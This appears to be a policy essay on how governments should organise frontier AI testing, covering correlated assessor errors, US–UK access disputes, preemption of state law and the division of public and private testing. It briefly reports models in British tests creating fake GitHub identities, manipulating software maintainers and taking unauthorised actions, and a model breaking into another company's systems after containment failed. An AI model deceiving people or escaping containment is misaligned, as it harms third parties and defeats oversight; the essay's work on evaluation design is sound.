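An authority might therefore do better with a weaker second assessor that works differently from the first. If the second missed 40% of dangers, independently of the first, both would miss a danger only 8% of the time.

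A common method raises ρ because it gives every assessor the same blind spots. If none of the network test's 400 tasks required the model to deceive a person, both assessors would underrate a model that was good at posing as a colleague. In British tests in July, models created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and manipulated the people who maintained real software, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

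Suppose two assessors share a method that cannot detect 10% of dangers, and each makes enough unrelated mistakes on the rest to bring its total miss rate to 20%. Both will then miss a danger about 11% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. A third assessor would reduce the joint miss rate only to about 10%, and adding more could not bring it below 10%. Shared test items, a shared token budget that is too small, and a shared AI grader that misreads certain answers all have the same effect.

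Shared suppliers are another source of correlated error. Irregular's misconfigured test environments affected Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan relays a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after the same type of mistake that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. These were failures to contain models, but a fault in a supplier's scoring software could also affect several developers at once and would be harder to notice.

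The 0.5 in the example is an illustration. An authority could estimate the real figure by giving its assessors the same models with deliberately hidden abilities and counting how often they missed the same ones. It would need a few dozen such models for a useful estimate.

### Washington's request for first access

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for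 every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the British institute out of pre-release tests of one of its models.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and developers could again give the British institute early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) added that the reversal also covered Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond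 to Reuters' request for comment, so the public evidence for the change is one newspaper's reporting.

A reasonable argument for letting American agencies test first is that a model good at finding software flaws may find them in American government systems, and officials want time to repair these before more people can use the model. But testing in sequence takes longer. If the American review used its full 30 days and the British institute then needed 20 business days, the two tests would take about 58 days, whereas both could finish within 30 if they ran in parallel. A developer in a hurry would probably release the model after the first test, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

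The episode also shows that one government can stop a second test with a request. Bloomberg describes the British institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but its money and expertise were of little use for this purpose without access to the model.

### Early partners and small developers

The White House also influences which companies can use a new model before its public release. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, that the administration was dictating who could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the "trusted partner" programme may be highly sought after among US companies.

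Partners can protect their systems and also learn about the model's capabilities before their competitors do. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that being named a trusted partner may be commercially valuable and that developers can gain an advantage in government procurement by cooperating. A single gatekeeper's mistakes are also hard to work around. For example, if officials overlook a company that makes hospital software, it has nowhere else to apply.

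Mitchell reports that the voluntary framework will probably leave out many companies with less advanced systems, so it places little direct burden on them. But smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. They also had less influence over the rules than large developers. Campus Technology relays a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wanted to keep comparing versions of a model (A/B testing) without government interference, and that the White House accepted this.

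Costs would matter more if testing became compulsory or a condition of government contracts. A $1 million assessment is 0.01% of a $10 billion development budget and 2% of a $50 million one. A month's delay would also hurt a company with one product more than a company with twenty. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by reserving its most expensive duties for the largest developers.

Daniel King, who supports the bill, suggests that Congress also use benchmark scores as a trigger for testing. If it did, some small developers would need tests too, and a public fund could pay for those tests. The fund would be affordable if few small developers reached the frontier, which seems likely given the cost of training.

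### Limits on state law

Congress could concentrate power further by preventing states from setting their own rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on audits, verification, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The clause is aimed at Illinois's audit law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

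The bill would let states keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors, and their rules for businesses and people that use AI. States could still set conditions for the AI systems they buy, so California could perhaps refuse to buy a model that nobody had independently tested. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the federal duties in court, so there would be several enforcers even though only one body would write the rules.

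Supporters can reasonably argue that a developer should not need separate audits for Illinois, New York and the federal government, particularly when so few people can do them. Three similar audits would occupy scarce assessors without giving the public three times as much information.

A weak federal office might license no assessors. If the limits on state law took effect immediately, the largest developers could avoid both state audits and federal verification for years, and would need only the yearly federal compliance audit. Congress could prevent this by keeping state audit laws in force until licensed assessors start work. It could also restore those laws if the federal office goes a year without a working system.

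### The case for central control

Scarce expertise is a strong reason to centralise testing. If a country divides 200 people who can test frontier models evenly among 20 organisations, each gets ten, and many will lack a biologist or a specialist in drawing out models' abilities. A single laboratory can put its best people on the most worrying model and retain what they learn. Stein and colleagues found that in fields such as aviation and medical devices, public bodies used continued access to information to develop standard guidelines, and private auditors could later take over some of the work.

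Central control can also reduce leaks, because fewer people handle dangerous tasks and unprotected models. The British tests in July led to 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, which shows that even a well-funded institute can lose control of a test. Every additional organisation that runs such tests has to learn to contain them. Central control does less to protect models' weights if developers' own security is weak, because a spy could steal the weights from the developers instead of the assessors. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile state from stealing their models.

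Developers also need a single decision on whether they can release a model. Suppose three authorities could each block a release, and each wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable models. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 27% of acceptable models would be wrongly blocked. Developers might also receive contradictory orders. With a single authority, everyone knows who is responsible, and officials can act quickly in an emergency.

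This last argument supports having one decision-maker much more than having one tester, because extra vetoes mostly cause delay, whereas extra tests give the decision-maker more evidence. In the network example, one official could read reports from two teams and then decide about the release. If the teams disagreed, the official would have to explain in writing why one report was more convincing.

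RUSI also argues that a shared standard would help developers resist political pressure, because each company now negotiates access with the government on its own. Shared rules can therefore avoid giving officials more discretion if the rules are public.

### Overlapping assessors and independent tests

For the most serious dangers, an authority could have two assessors test each model without seeing each other's results. Each could use perhaps a quarter of its time for tests that it designed itself and did not share with the other assessor or the authority. In the earlier example, the common method could not detect 10% of dangers. If the second assessor's own tests detected half of that 10%, the chance of both assessors missing a danger would fall from about 11% to about 6%.

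These independent tests would not produce comparable scores, so a worrying result should lead to further investigation before it changes the verdict. Assessors would also have to publish their general approach afterwards, so that others could judge whether they had found a real danger or used a faulty test.

Overlap accounts for half of the 108 yearly assessments in the example above, and the field does not have enough people for that now. An authority could start by requiring a second assessor only when a model is close to a threshold or the developer plans to publish the weights.

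### Shared public facilities

A government could help new assessors by lending them secure rooms, computing and test equipment. A university group with a good idea for a biology test could then run it without raising half a million dollars or building its own secure site. Stein and colleagues recommend funding public testing institutes and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. They also recommend that the institutes train other assessors and share tools with them, such as Inspect, the British institute's software for running evaluations.

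However, shared tools can raise ρ. If every assessor used the same simulated company network and it contained a fault, they would all get the same wrong result. The facility should therefore maintain at least two environments built by different suppliers and let assessors bring their own. Assessors could safely share the parts that have little influence on the result, such as the building and the processors.

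Whoever runs the facility could also become a gatekeeper by deciding who may use it. Published booking rules that reserve some time for newcomers would make favouritism harder.

### Recognition between countries

Countries could also make better use of scarce assessors by recognising one another's accreditation or test results. If the United States recognised British accreditation, British assessors could test models for American purposes, which would increase the supply of assessors. If it accepted a British test result in place of its own, the developer would save time, but the model would be tested once instead of twice. An authority that already had an American report should therefore not count a foreign certificate based on that report as further evidence.

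Recognising another country's results makes most sense for routine work, such as automated tests with clear answers. For dangerous abilities, it would be better if the two countries recognised each other's assessors but both still tested the model. They could divide the development of new tasks, with one country concentrating on biology and the other on hacking, and exchange some of the tasks through secure channels.

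An agreement would also need to guarantee access. In September, the British institute could not get the model, and recognition of its competence would not have helped. The two governments could agree that each receives a new model within a few days of the other, except when one of them gives written notice of a specific security problem. A short time limit on the exception would still allow urgent repairs to American systems.

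The European Union depends less on such promises because the Commission can demand access by law. But RUSI points out that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. If the US government used export controls to forbid that access, a developer might have to break US or EU rules, or leave one of the two markets.

Countries without a testing institute would gain less, because they could rely on American or British results but could not check them or decide which dangers to test for. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to push more countries towards open ones, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. An international agreement could give countries without an institute places on testing teams, at least for tests that use no secret intelligence.

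### Dividing the work between state and private testers

The comparison of nine auditing systems, mostly American, by Stein and colleagues is the most systematic guide to which tests the state should run itself. It examined who develops the audit, collects the evidence and judges it. Public bodies did more of this work when the possible harm was severe or uncertain, claims were costly to verify, or the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body assessed only the auditors.

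Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most critical model tests, especially those that need more than black-box access. A publicly supervised private market could provide black-box tests and audits of governance and security, which are closer to existing work in other industries.

Their evidence shows how governments divide the work, but not which division is safest, because they did not measure how well the systems work and nine cases are too few to separate one cause from another. Aviation is also an awkward model, since the American regulator left parts of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing's own employees. Still, the reasoning makes sense for tests that depend on secret intelligence, which a government will not share with many private firms.

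It is less convincing for tests of whether a model might escape its developer's control. Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research have specialised in these, and most of the sensitive information belongs to the developers. The authority could appoint such groups and pay them from a common fund, which would keep their expertise without letting developers choose them. A reasonable division might be:

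| Work | Who leads | Who provides the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and weapons tests that use secret threat information | A public body | A cleared team that does not belong to that body |
| Tests for scheming and loss of control | Private specialists that the authority appoints | The public body, on a sample of models |
| Tests of safeguards through an ordinary API | Private assessors | Other private assessors, since these tests are easy to repeat |
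| Audits of a company's governance and security | Private auditors | The public body, through accreditation and spot checks |

The state would need many more people even with this division. Stein and colleagues estimated that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of auditing staff. They scaled the staff of existing regulators to the size of the 2024 AI industry, which gave 100–200 people based on medical device regulation and 1,250–2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity regulation. The range is wide, so the estimate is only a rough guide, and the industry has grown since.

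The American testing centre has a yearly budget of $10 million. If each employee cost $250,000, including equipment and overheads, that would pay for 40 people, enough for three teams of a dozen. If each team completed six assessments, the centre could cover 18 of the 108 in the earlier example. On this budget, it could test a few of the most worrying models itself and would have to appoint outside assessors for the rest.
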